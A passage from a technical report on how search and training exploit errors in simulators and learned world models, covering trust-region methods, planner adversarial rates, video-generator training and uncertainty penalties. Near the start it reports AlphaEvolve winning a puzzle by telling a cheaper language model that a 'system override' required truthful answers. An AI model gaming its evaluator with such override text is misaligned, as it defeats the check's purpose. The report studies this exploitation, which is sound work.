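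A checker can calculate a function's value exactly at 1,000 points and still miss a dip between two of them. The moving-sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A checker can test only a finite number of positions along the way, so a sofa might cut through the wall between two of them, just as a simulated ball can pass through a wall between time steps. The team's checker counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this checker, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa and found new shapes for variants of the problem.

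These repairs rely on the mathematical conditions having exact definitions, so with enough care a checker can be completely right about whether a candidate meets them. In engineering, a program that predicts the stiffness of steel can be wrong even if its arithmetic is exact.

Learned components are harder to repair. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the faults that AlphaEvolve exploited. In one experiment, its programs had to find a prize behind one of several doors by questioning a cheaper language model, which played characters who did not always have to tell the truth. AlphaEvolve got a perfect score by telling the model that a system override now required it to answer truthfully. A character following the puzzle's rules, which the model was supposed to simulate, would have ignored the message. No change to the arithmetic could fix this,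 and a filter for that message might miss many other wordings that work.

### Trust regions for cheap models

Engineers often have two simulators for the same design problem. The accurate one might take hours per design, which may be too slow to use for the whole search. The fast one takes seconds because it uses a coarser mesh or is a neural network trained on earlier results from the accurate one, but a search that relies only on it can exploit its errors. The trust-region method searches with the fast simulator but limits how far each step can go, and uses the accurate simulator to adjust the limit.

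Let $f(x)$ be the accurate model's prediction for design $x$, such as its drag, and let $m(x)$ be the faster model's prediction. The aim is to minimize $f$. Each round starts from a design $x_k$ and a maximum step length $\Delta_k$.

1. Correct the cheap model so that its value and slope agree with the accurate model at the current design:
$$m_k(x) = m(x) + \big[f(x_k) - m(x_k)\big] + \big[\nabla f(x_k) - \nabla m(x_k)\big]\cdot(x - x_k).$$
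2. Search the corrected model for the best design within a distance $\Delta_k$ of $x_k$. Call it $x_k + s$.
3. Run the accurate model on that design and compare the actual improvement with the predicted one:
$$r = \frac{f(x_k) - f(x_k + s)}{m_k(x_k) - m_k(x_k + s)}.$$
4. Keep the new design if it is a real improvement, and otherwise stay at $x_k$. A typical rule halves the maximum step if $r$ is below 0.25, doubles it if $r$ is above 0.75, and leaves it unchanged in between.

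Suppose that changing a wing's thickness by $x$ changes its drag by $x^2 - x$ according to the accurate model. The best change is therefore 0.5, which reduces drag by 0.25. The corrected cheap model predicts a change of $-x$, which has the right slope at the start but implies that a thicker wing is always better. A search that used only this model would keep adding thickness forever. With a maximum step of 2, the trust-region method does this instead:

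| Maximum step | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | $r$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −1 | Reject the design, halve the step |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Reject the design, halve the step |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Keep the design and the step limit |

The fast model is still wrong about thick wings, but the error wastes only two runs of the accurate model. The method works in general because the correction in the first step gives both models the same value and slope at the current design. If the models are smooth, they then nearly agree close to that design, so a short enough step will bring a real improvement if the accurate model's slope isn't zero. Under standard conditions, the method ends up where the accurate model's slope is zero. However, that may be only the best design in its neighbourhood, with a better one further away than the method searched. The method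 also needs the accurate model's slope, which some programs can't supply, and it makes little sense for designs that can't change gradually.

Each comparison tests the fast model on the design that the search picked, where exploitation is most likely. Ensembles and uncertainty penalties instead try to estimate where a model is unreliable without running a better one. The trust-region method, however, guarantees improvement only as measured by the accurate model. If both models use four-cornered cells, the accurate one will also overrate checkerboards, and the method will accept steps towards them. The method wouldn't have prevented Drela's bumps either, because his airflow program calculated lower drag with them at the one condition in the score.

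## Planning and training inside learned world models

A trust-region search works because the engineer can check each step against a more accurate model. A planner that searches in a learned world model can usually check its plans only against the environment itself, and people train world models largely to avoid trying plans there.

### How a search leaves the training data

Suppose a robot arm slides cups across a table, and in every recorded run its hand moves slower than 20 cm per second. The cup always travels with the hand and stops when the hand stops, so a world model trained on these runs learns to predict that. A planner then uses the model to search for the quickest way to get a cup to the far edge, and tries a shove at 2 metres per second. On a real table the cup would fall over, but the model predicts a cup standing at the far edge, because every cup in its data was standing.

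This model would pass a test on more recordings of the same kind. But its predictions are wrong for shoves faster than those recorded, and the search chooses these shoves because they score better. Training has ended by then, so the cup's fall is never added to the training data. The predicted image doesn't reveal the error either, because it shows an ordinary cup on an ordinary table.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons this problem gets worse when a robot policy trains inside a model that generates video. The model produces each stretch of video from frames it produced earlier, so a small early error becomes part of the input for everything that follows. As the policy trains, its actions also drift away from the recorded ones.

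Researchers have long compared a planner's exploitation of model errors to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized until a classifier confidently mislabels them. Tian and colleagues made one by adjusting a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. In planning, the actions correspond to the image and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. Tian and colleagues cite Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper among earlier works that made this comparison. They also cite Rinu Boney and colleagues, who in 2019 showed a case in which the true return fell from one planning round to the next while the predicted return stayed high.

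The theorem on exploitable models proves that misranked pairs of policies nearly always exist, but not how often a planner encounters one. Measuring that requires executing the plans outside the learned model.

### A cross-entropy planner, round by round

Tian and colleagues did this with three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. The planner encodes a camera image of the current situation and an image of the goal as lists of numbers. Each candidate plan consists of five blocks of five actions. The world model predicts the encoded image after each block, and the planner scores the candidate by the distance between the last prediction and the encoded goal, where smaller is better. The cross-entropy method narrows down the candidates over 30 rounds, as described earlier, and returns the mean of its final distribution as the plan. The planner observes the real environment only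 in the first image, and the model predicts every later state.

On Wall, the task with the door between two rooms, success fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues also measured the true cost, which is the same distance calculated from the image the plan actually leads to. The median true cost fell at first, then began to rise after round 11. Across Wall and two other tasks, the full search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

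To see why the search goes wrong, they executed 50 candidates from a single round and compared predicted and true costs. In round 10, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. In round 20, only 44% did. This percentage is much like the "real share" of a score in the section on the optimizer's curse. If we apply that section's formula, the variance of the errors grew from about 0.2 times the variance in real quality to about 1.3 times.

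A likely reason is that the candidates become more alike. In the early rounds, some action sequences lead toward the door and others go nowhere, so even a mediocre model can distinguish them. By round 20, most of them should look nearly perfect in the model. The real differences between them are then small, so the ranking depends mainly on the model's errors.

Giving the planner 900 candidates per round instead of 300 didn't significantly improve success on Wall (45% versus 39%).

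### How often the search loses a good plan

Tian and colleagues count the problems that the planner solves in at least one round, then calculate the share of these that the final plan fails. They call this share the adversarial rate. The table gives their results for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. MPPI is a planner like the cross-entropy method (CEM), but it weights candidates by their predicted scores instead of keeping a fixed number of the best.

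| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
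| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The same kind of model can be safe on one task and badly exploitable on another. CEM with DINO-WM lost more than half of its solutions on Wall but none on PushT or PointMaze. A model's general reputation for accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whether to plan with it on a particular task.

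The adversarial rate probably overstates the damage that longer searches do. A plan that changes from round to round will solve some problems briefly by luck, and the rate counts each of those as a lost solution. On Wall, CEM solved 82% of the problems in at least one round, but never more than 56% in any single round. A more conservative measure is the drop in success rate from the best round to the last, which was 17 percentage points on Wall, 4 on Cube (where a robot arm moves a cube) and 3 on TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms.

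In this study, programmed simulators take the place of reality, so every plan can start from exactly the same state. But the results cover only the difference between a learned model and a programmed simulator. If a plan had succeeded because of a bug in the simulator, it would have counted as a success.

### Why the bad plans are hard to detect

The obvious remedy is to detect and discard exploiting plans. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for identifying them on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. They measured how often a randomly chosen failing plan received a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. Perfect detection gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

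| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted final state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The distance score does badly because the *predicted* ending of a failing plan looks normal. On Wall, all but one of these endings were as close to the training data as a real image is, and on Cube 95% were. They look normal because the planner has spent 30 rounds making the prediction look like the goal, which is an ordinary image.

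Restricting the actions helps only a little. Tian and colleagues clipped every action to the range found in the training data, which raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it on Cube from 64% to 61% and on TwoRoom from 77% to 70%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range before clipping. The failing plans on Cube combine ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicts, so a plan can fall outside the training data even when each of its actions is ordinary.

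Stopping early works better on Wall, where stopping at a round chosen on separate problems gives 56%. But choosing that round requires executing plans, and the best round differs between tasks.

### The error behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues found that the fault on the Wall task came from the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the camera images, but only one in the position labels stored with them. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large.

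The model's loss on validation data was normal. Validation data usually come from the same recordings as the training data. If these did, they contained the same wrong labels, and a model that reproduced the mistake would still have had a normal loss. Bastani and colleagues' second straight line had the same problem, because new data from the same source contain the same error and so cannot reveal it.

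Further training with corrected labels raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. On a set of 50 problems, training with corrected labels led to 84% success, compared with 42% for the same amount of training on the original labels, so correcting the labels caused the improvement. Incorrect labels can't explain every result in the table, though, because LeWM's planner lost 47% of its solutions on Reacher, where Tian and colleagues report no labeling mistake.

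### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also found a way to repair the planner that doesn't require knowing about the labels. They trained a small second network on real recordings to do the reverse of a world model: estimate the action that led from one encoded image to the next. During planning, the planner runs this network on the predicted images and penalizes a plan if the estimated actions differ from the planned ones.

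As a simplified example, suppose an action of 1 moves the agent 2 units, but the world model predicts 1 unit. To cover 6 units, the plan will use an action of 6. The second network has learned from real images that a 6-unit move takes an action of 3. The planned action doesn't match this estimate, so the plan is penalized. The check can catch this error because the two networks learned the relationship between actions and movement separately, and only the world model learned it incorrectly.

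These world models predict one image for every five actions, and many sequences of five produce the same result. For example, three steps right and then two left end in the same place as two left and then three right. A network therefore can't recover the individual actions from the images before and after them, but on tasks like these it can recover their sum. On TwoRoom, a network explained 96% of the variation in the sum, while one trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

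Let $g$ be the second network's estimate, $\hat{z}_t$ the predicted encoded image after block $t$ (with $\hat{z}_0$ the current one), and $s(a_t)$ the sum of the actions in block $t$. The mismatch for a plan $a$ is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5} \big\lVert g(\hat{z}_{t-1}, \hat{z}_{t}) - s(a_t) \big\rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimizes

$$\tilde{c}(a) = \hat{c}(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat{c})}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a),$$

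where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard deviations $\sigma$, taken over the candidates in the current round, put the cost and the mismatch on the same scale.

With this penalty, success on Wall after all 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Success on Cube rose from 64% to 79%. MPPI with JEPA-WM improved most, from 56% to 94% on Wall. The second network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 for Cube, and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. A penalty on disagreement within an ensemble of five world models achieved 61% success on Wall.

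This repair is effective and takes little extra work, but it has limits. It raised success only from 37% to 41% on Reacher, where the effects of a robot's joint torques don't simply add up. Success was lower with the check in five of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, falling from 100% to 92% on PointMaze and from 67% to 52% on PushT with JEPA-WM. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and leaving sound planners unchanged. They suggest that about 50 problems are enough to measure the rate, which is easy in a simulator but would take 1,500 executions on a physical robot at 30 rounds per problem.

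More search also makes the check less effective, at least on Wall. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to 60, success with the check dropped from 76% to 65%, still above the 28% without it. The drop suggests that the planner was finding plans that were wrong but still consistent with their own predictions. The extra rounds made little difference on Cube and TwoRoom.

### Robot policies trained on generated video

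A planner's mistake causes one failed attempt, but a policy trained inside a world model can learn to repeat the mistake, because reinforcement learning makes any behavior that earned a reward more likely.

WoVR trains vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return robot movements. These models usually learn by imitating human demonstrations. Improving them by trial and error on a physical robot is slow, so Jiang, Zhou and colleagues trained the model inside a 5-billion-parameter video generator adapted to respond to robot actions. The model chooses some actions, the generator produces the next frames, and the model uses those frames to choose its next actions. A separate network processes the generated frames and gives a reward of 1 if it classifies the task as complete.

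In one reported example, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the grasp fails when the robot carries it out. Rewarding that video would teach the policy a movement that doesn't work. The reward network scores only the video, so it could score the video correctly and still reward a grasp that fails on the robot.

Jiang and colleagues saw signs of this during training. The success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the success rate in LIBERO, a programmed simulator of tabletop tasks that served as the actual environment in these experiments, lagged behind. They used several measures against this. The generator always receives the first real frame along with the latest generated ones, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some practice attempts start from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the generator doesn't have to produce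 the whole lead-up. Partway through training, they also run the improved policy in LIBERO, record 1,000 attempts, and retrain the generator on them.

Starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success on LIBERO from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in generated video, reached 50.9%. WMPO uses a different and less accurate video generator, however, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of controlling exploitation. Experiments with parts of WoVR removed are more informative. On two of the four groups of tasks, average success was:

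| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstration only | 50.0% |
| WoVR, generator trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| WoVR, all practice attempts start at the beginning | 79.7% |
| Full WoVR, with 1,500 original attempts and 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

With the same amount of data, recordings of the improved policy added 5 points, and the later starting points added 2.8. Most of the improvement came without retraining the world model to match the policy, so practice in an imperfect model was still useful here. It also made better use of the recordings than ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 44.6% across all four groups with the same number of attempts.

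Jiang and colleagues then tested the policies on physical robots, running 30 trials of each of three tasks per robot. On a Franka arm, successes rose from 46 of 90 with the original policy to 58 with WMPO and 72 with WoVR. On a less precise arm, the AgileX Piper, the counts were 14, 17 and 26. The difference between 17 and 26 could easily be chance, but the Franka result is less likely to be.

In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extend the system to several cameras and longer tasks. Packing a phone takes four stages, and the policy practises each one separately from recorded starting points, which keeps the generated videos short. Success on the physical robot rose from 30% to 75%. A policy has to try new actions to improve, but they found that adding separate noise to every action makes the arm jitter, and the generator predicts jittery motion poorly. They therefore use noise that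 stays coherent across neighbouring actions.

### A detector that appears to work

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, take a different approach and reduce the reward for unreliable video. They trained a network to estimate how far a generated clip of eight frames departs from what would really happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. To get training examples, they fed recorded actions into the generator and compared its clips with the recorded video. During practice, the reward $R$ for a clip with score $H$ becomes

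$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R.$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a successful-looking clip with a score of 0.5 keeps 85% of its reward.

The network's detection score was 0.94 on 50 hand-labelled clips. Tian and colleagues' detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on the same scale. Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than chance, because the clips with wrong content tended to look better.

This detector may have done so much better partly because it learned from comparisons with real outcomes, whereas most of Tian and colleagues' scores measured only how unusual a prediction or an action was. A difference in the tests matters more for exploitation. Tian and colleagues tested their scores on plans that a search had selected for looking successful, whereas the 50 clips presumably came from recorded actions that no search had selected, since the comparison with other measures needed a recording of what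 really happened. Training a policy against the reduced reward favors clips that get past both the reward network and the detector, and a score of 0.94 on ordinary clips doesn't show how well the detector would catch those.

Training results were mixed. After 200 training steps on LIBERO, the reduced reward raised success by 8.0 points on one group of tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on a third. A stronger reduction ($\alpha = 1$) raised success on the third group by 2.2 points, but Chen and colleagues found this by comparing strengths on the benchmark itself, so some of the gain may come from the optimizer's curse. On a physical G1 robot, successes over two tasks rose from 27 of 40 with the original policy to 32 of 40. Chen and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and chance could easily produce a difference of five successes in 40 trials.

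### When exploitation stays small

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, found little sign that their planner exploited its learned model on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task with chaotic dynamics. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the differences between predicted and actual returns were "quite small". They conclude that the policy "may not exploit the learned model", and suggest that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step are the reasons. They checked only this task and acknowledge that models of other environments might be less accurate.

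The search budget may matter as much as the horizon. This version of Dream-MPC plans 15 steps ahead, which isn't especially short, but it evaluates only five candidate plans per decision, all based on a trained policy, and improves each of them once. That takes 75 predictions from the world model, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an older planner based on the cross-entropy method. A search this small has few chances to find an error in the model, and it stays close to the actions the policy would have taken. When Spieler and Behnke tried longer horizons and more rounds of improvement with another world model, performance got worse in some environments, which they suspect was due to model error.

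Replanning is the other likely protection. The agent carries out part or all of its plan, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. This helps even if the model never improves. Suppose a robot is 8 metres from its goal and always travels one and a half times as far as its model predicts. Its first plan takes it 12 metres, so it overshoots by 4. It then plans a 4-metre return but travels 6 metres, ending 2 metres from the goal. Each new plan halves the remaining error.

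The benchmark's own rules for Wall allow replanning. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan raised the total to 88%, recovering about three quarters of the failures. Adding the round-trip check raised it only to 89%. However, the rules stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to deteriorate. The result therefore shows that replanning can recover from ordinary planning mistakes, but it does not show how well replanning would recover from the failures that appear after 30 rounds.

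The results on Cube were less encouraging. A single plan solved 64% of the problems, and planning twice solved only 70%, compared with 81% when the planner also used the round-trip check. Tian and colleagues point out that most benchmarks report only results with replanning, which can hide how often a single search fails. A good score may mislead someone who has to commit to a whole plan in advance.

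Replanning also can't undo damage, such as a drink the robot has already spilled. And if the model stays the same, the planner may choose the same exploit again. In the maze from the beginning of this report, the agent bumps into the wall, sees that it hasn't moved, and plans again. The model still predicts that the agent can pass through the wall, so the planner's shortest route still goes that way.

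## Making simulator errors harder to exploit

Replanning doesn't make a search less likely to favor exploits, but other methods try to. The oldest is to add noise to the simulation. Suppose a simulated light sensor always reads 66 at a certain distance from a lamp. Evolution can then produce a controller that turns whenever the reading is 66, which fails on a real robot whose sensor varies between 61 and 75 at that distance. If the simulated reading varies too, evolution no longer favors controllers that rely on the exact number.

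### Sensor noise and minimal simulations

Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, summarizes experiments by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey and by an earlier team on how much noise a simulator should have. The closer the simulated noise was to the real amount, the better the controllers were. Where an exact match is impossible, Meeden recommends erring toward too much noise, because a search can exploit regularities that exist only in a simulator with too little.

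If the simulated noise is too heavy, a controller can exploit the noise itself. For example, a robot that turns towards whichever side has more open space may get stuck in a corner where both sides look the same. In simulation, heavy noise soon makes one side look more open by chance, and the robot escapes. A real robot with steadier sensors could stay in the corner for much longer.

The kind of noise also matters. Programmers usually give each simulated sensor an independent random error. Meeden put two light sensors an inch apart, with separate circuit boards and batteries, and recorded them every second for a minute. The correlation between their readings was only 0.05 with a lamp one foot away, but 0.85 with the lamp two feet away and 0.98 in a darkened room.

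Independent noise therefore gives a search something false to use. If three sensors have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, the error of their average has a standard deviation of only 1.7, so a controller gains by averaging them. If the three sensors share a single error, averaging doesn't reduce it at all, and the controller relies on precision that the real robot lacks. (Shared errors can also help a real robot, because they cancel when it compares its left sensors with its right ones.)

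Meeden tested this on a small robot that had to keep facing a light while the experimenter's program kept knocking it off course. Controllers evolved first in simulation and then on the robot. With 5% noise, controllers that started in a simulator with partly shared noise ended with an average score of 0.795 on the robot, compared with 0.763 for independent noise, a statistically significant difference. The evidence is thin, though. Both groups got much worse immediately after the move to the robot, and the difference between them wasn't significant at that point. With 10% noise, the two models performed about equally well. Only one of the four comparisons was significant, and if the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant by chance nearly a fifth of the time.

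The sensor measurements are more convincing than the evolved controllers. Aljalbout and colleagues report that many simulators still use simple random noise of a fixed size, while real sensor noise often depends on the situation and persists from one moment to the next.

Nick Jakobi later proposed a more radical use of noise, called minimal simulation, which Meeden also describes. The designer accurately models only the features of the world that the controller is supposed to use. Everything else can be arbitrary, as long as it varies so much that no successful controller could depend on it. Such a simulator is easy to build and fast to run, but the designer must know in advance which features matter. A designer who assumed that a six-legged robot touches the floor only with its feet would have made every other contact unreliable, so evolution could never have found the robot that walked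 on its elbows.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization applies the same idea to the physics. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, researchers vary factors such as masses, delays, lighting, textures and object properties during training.

When plans are tested in several simulators with different friction values, an exploit that needs a particular value works in only some of them. If an exploit scores 50 points in one simulator out of ten and nothing in the others, it averages 5 points and loses to a plan that scores 10 everywhere without exploiting errors. But an exploit worth 200 points in that one simulator averages 20 and still wins. A method called EPOpt reduces this danger by training a policy on the simulators where it does worst. When Muratore and colleagues used EPOpt with the worst fifth of simulators, the resulting policies performed better in hard conditions such as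 low friction, but somewhat worse in normal ones.

How many simulators are enough? SPOTA, the algorithm that Muratore and colleagues designed to limit simulation optimization bias, keeps adding simulators until a test tells it to stop:

1. Draw some simulators at random (five in the first round) and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set of simulators and continue training from the candidate, to get a rival policy fitted to that set. Do this 20 times, with a new set each time.
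3. In each fresh simulator, subtract the candidate's score from the rival's, using the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. If the rival does worse, use a better rival or count the difference as zero.
4. From these differences, calculate an upper limit on their average, with about 95% confidence.
5. If the limit is below a chosen threshold, keep the candidate. Otherwise, start again with more simulators in every set.

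The earlier example with rough and slippery floors shows why the sets have to grow. Plan C is the best compromise, yet it seems to fall short by 4 points against plans fitted to a single floor, and by an average of 2 points against plans fitted to two floors. With small sets, the algorithm would reject even the best possible policy.

Muratore and colleagues tried SPOTA on two machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball in the middle, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Training stopped once the limit on the shortfall was below 50 points out of a possible 2,000 for the ball, and below 60 out of a possible 2,500 for the pole. An ordinary policy, trained in one simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values, solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines it succeeded in 2 of 40 trials with the ball and none of 10 with the pole. The policies from SPOTA and EPOpt mostly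 succeeded on the real machines without any training on them.

This is good evidence for randomization, at least on two fairly simple machines. It is much weaker evidence for SPOTA's stopping rule, because EPOpt has no such rule and its policies also transferred. The rule also takes a lot of computation, since every round trains 21 policies to keep one.

The stopping rule also can't detect an effect that every simulator leaves out. All the policies had a larger reality gap on the cart than on the plate. Muratore and colleagues suspect the cause is the plastic gear that drives the cart, which wears heavily. They had randomized the gear's radius, but none of their simulators included wear.

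The same applies to faults in how a simulator calculates motion. The twitching body part described earlier gains 3% more energy at every step because of the explicit Euler method. If drag stays the same, making the part 20% heavier reduces the gain to about 2.3%, and making it 20% lighter raises the gain to 4%. Twitching still adds energy in every version, so randomizing the mass does nothing to discourage it.

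Varying one parameter can sometimes make up for an effect missing from the simulator. A policy that copes with a wide range of friction values may also cope with a worn gear, if wear acts much like extra friction. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how Tiboni and others, partly for this reason, use data recorded from the real system to choose the ranges. The substitution works only to the extent that the missing effect resembles something the simulators already vary.

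### Randomize or measure?

Some robotics teams are moving away from heavy randomization and measuring their robots more carefully instead, according to Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026). In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, they argue that too much randomization makes policies overly conservative. For example, if a policy has to work on both ice and carpet but can't detect which one the robot is on, the robot will walk slowly even on carpet. Theirs is a position paper by people who work on one company's humanoid robots, and it doesn't measure how much performance is lost.

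Aljalbout and colleagues, in contrast, still rank randomization among the most popular methods, and say it contributed to robot hands that manipulate objects and to champion-level drone racing. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the survey's general approach is to make the simulator as accurate as possible first, then use methods such as randomization for the remaining gap. Better measurements allow narrower randomization ranges, so the policy can be less conservative.

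The survey also describes neural networks that learn to correct a physics engine's predictions from real data. Another common practice is to penalize large actions and abrupt changes between actions. Such a penalty would have discouraged the twitching swimmers without anyone having to find the fault in the simulator, but it would also discourage a fast movement that works in reality.

### Short simulated rollouts

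A world model's errors are spread over the weights of a neural network, so nobody can list the uncertain parameters and vary them. Most remedies instead limit how much a policy relies on the model's predictions.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, limit the length of simulated runs. Their method, MBPO, lets the policy act in the real environment and stores the states it visits. It then picks stored states at random, simulates only the next $k$ steps from each, and trains the policy on the results. Even in a task that lasts hundreds of steps, the model's errors can build up over only $k$ steps.

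To choose $k$, Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how far the real score can fall below the score predicted from these short runs:

$$2r_{\max}\Big[\gamma^{k+1}h^2\,\varepsilon_\pi + \gamma^{k}h\,\varepsilon_\pi + k\,h\,\varepsilon_m\Big].$$

$r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $h$ is the effective horizon. $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the old policy, which collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error under the new policy. The first two terms come from starting in states that the old policy visited. Longer runs reduce these terms but increase the third.

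After $k$ steps, simulating one more lowers the formula's limit on the error whenever $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a model error $\varepsilon_m$ nine tenths as large as the policy difference $\varepsilon_\pi$, the limit is lowest at 11 steps. If the model error is larger than the policy difference, the limit is lowest at zero steps, which means not using the model at all. The limit is useful only as a guide, since with $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and 11 steps it allows an error of nearly 2,000 points even though no policy can score above 100.

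Janner and colleagues report that short runs and an ensemble together were enough to prevent model exploitation in their experiments. But short runs only stop small errors from building up. In the maze with the faulty wall, a single simulated step from the neighbouring cell is enough to carry the agent through. The method also runs the policy in the real maze, which helps here because the agent hits the wall and adds the collision to the data for the next version of the model.

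### Penalties for uncertainty

Often there is no going back, because all the engineers have is a fixed log of past behaviour. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the method called MOPO amounts to a single round of MBPO. It learns a model from the log once and trains a policy in it, with no chance to correct the model afterwards. To compensate, *MOPO* (2020) lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

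$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The estimate usually comes from an ensemble of networks trained on the same log. If their predictions differ, the log probably contained few similar cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the estimate should reflect what the model doesn't know for lack of data and ignore randomness in the environment itself, since someone can know that a die is fair without knowing which number will come up. MOPO's original tests used a cruder estimate, the largest random variation that any of the networks predicted, and later researchers tried other measures.

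The method works only if $\lambda$ is chosen well. Suppose the log of the robot arm that slides cups across a table contains thousands of slow pushes, a few quicker pushes by an expert and no fast shoves. The predictions are accurate for both kinds of push but wrong for shoves, which actually knock the cup over.

| Plan | Predicted score | $u$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.25$ | With $\lambda = 0.7$ | With $\lambda = 1$ |
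|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast shove | 10 | 6 | **8.5** | 5.8 | 4 |
| Expert's quick push | 9 | 4 | 8 | **6.2** | 5 |
| Slow push | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

Below 0.5, the planner still chooses the shove. Above 0.75, it ignores the expert and pushes slowly. It finds the best plan only between these values, and the log contains no information about where this range lies.

Too much caution seems to be common in practice. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that, with good error estimates and the right $\lambda$, MOPO should in theory only improve on the behaviour in its log, but that it often fails to match expert performance even when the log contains it. The paper mentions this in passing and gives no figures for the size of the loss.

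*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty, classifying every state-action pair as known or unknown. In the version that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, a pair counts as unknown if the ensemble members' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Any plan that uses an unknown pair enters an extra state called HALT, receives a large negative reward and can never leave.

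The difference matters most for large errors. If a fault in the model adds 1,000 points to a plan, a penalty of 10 won't stop a planner that uses MOPO from choosing it. With MOReL, the plan doesn't get those points if the ensemble disagrees enough to trigger the cutoff. But MOReL doesn't penalize a plan if the disagreement is just below the threshold.

MOPO's policy is also guaranteed to do as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small, provided that $u$ is an upper bound on the model's error. An ensemble gives only a rough estimate of that bound, but roboticists have adopted the approach anyway. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a similar penalty to every simulated step while training policies for real robots.

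### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Janner and colleagues train each network in their ensemble on its own random resample of the same log, with some records repeated and others left out. A large resample has about a 63% chance of including any particular record. Suppose the maze log contains just one collision with a certain wall, and a network learns about the wall only if its resample includes that collision. With five networks, there is an 89% chance that some learn about the wall and others don't, in which case their disagreement warns the planner.

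Resampling doesn't help when every position label in the log is wrong in the same way, because every resample contains the same mistake. The data behind the failures that Tian and colleagues found on the Wall task had this problem. Five networks might all predict that an action moves the agent between 0.98 and 1.02 units when it really moves 2. Because the predictions are so similar, the penalty is close to zero even though the error is large.

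Real cases can be less clear-cut. On Wall, penalizing disagreement in an ensemble did help, but less than the round-trip check or correcting the labels. Perhaps it helped because the networks had learned the wrong distances to different degrees.

The search makes this problem worse because it optimizes a score that now includes the penalty. The penalty lowers the scores of plans that exploit errors where the networks' predictions differ, so the remaining exploits rely on errors that the networks share, which the ensemble can't detect.

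### Asking people what looks real

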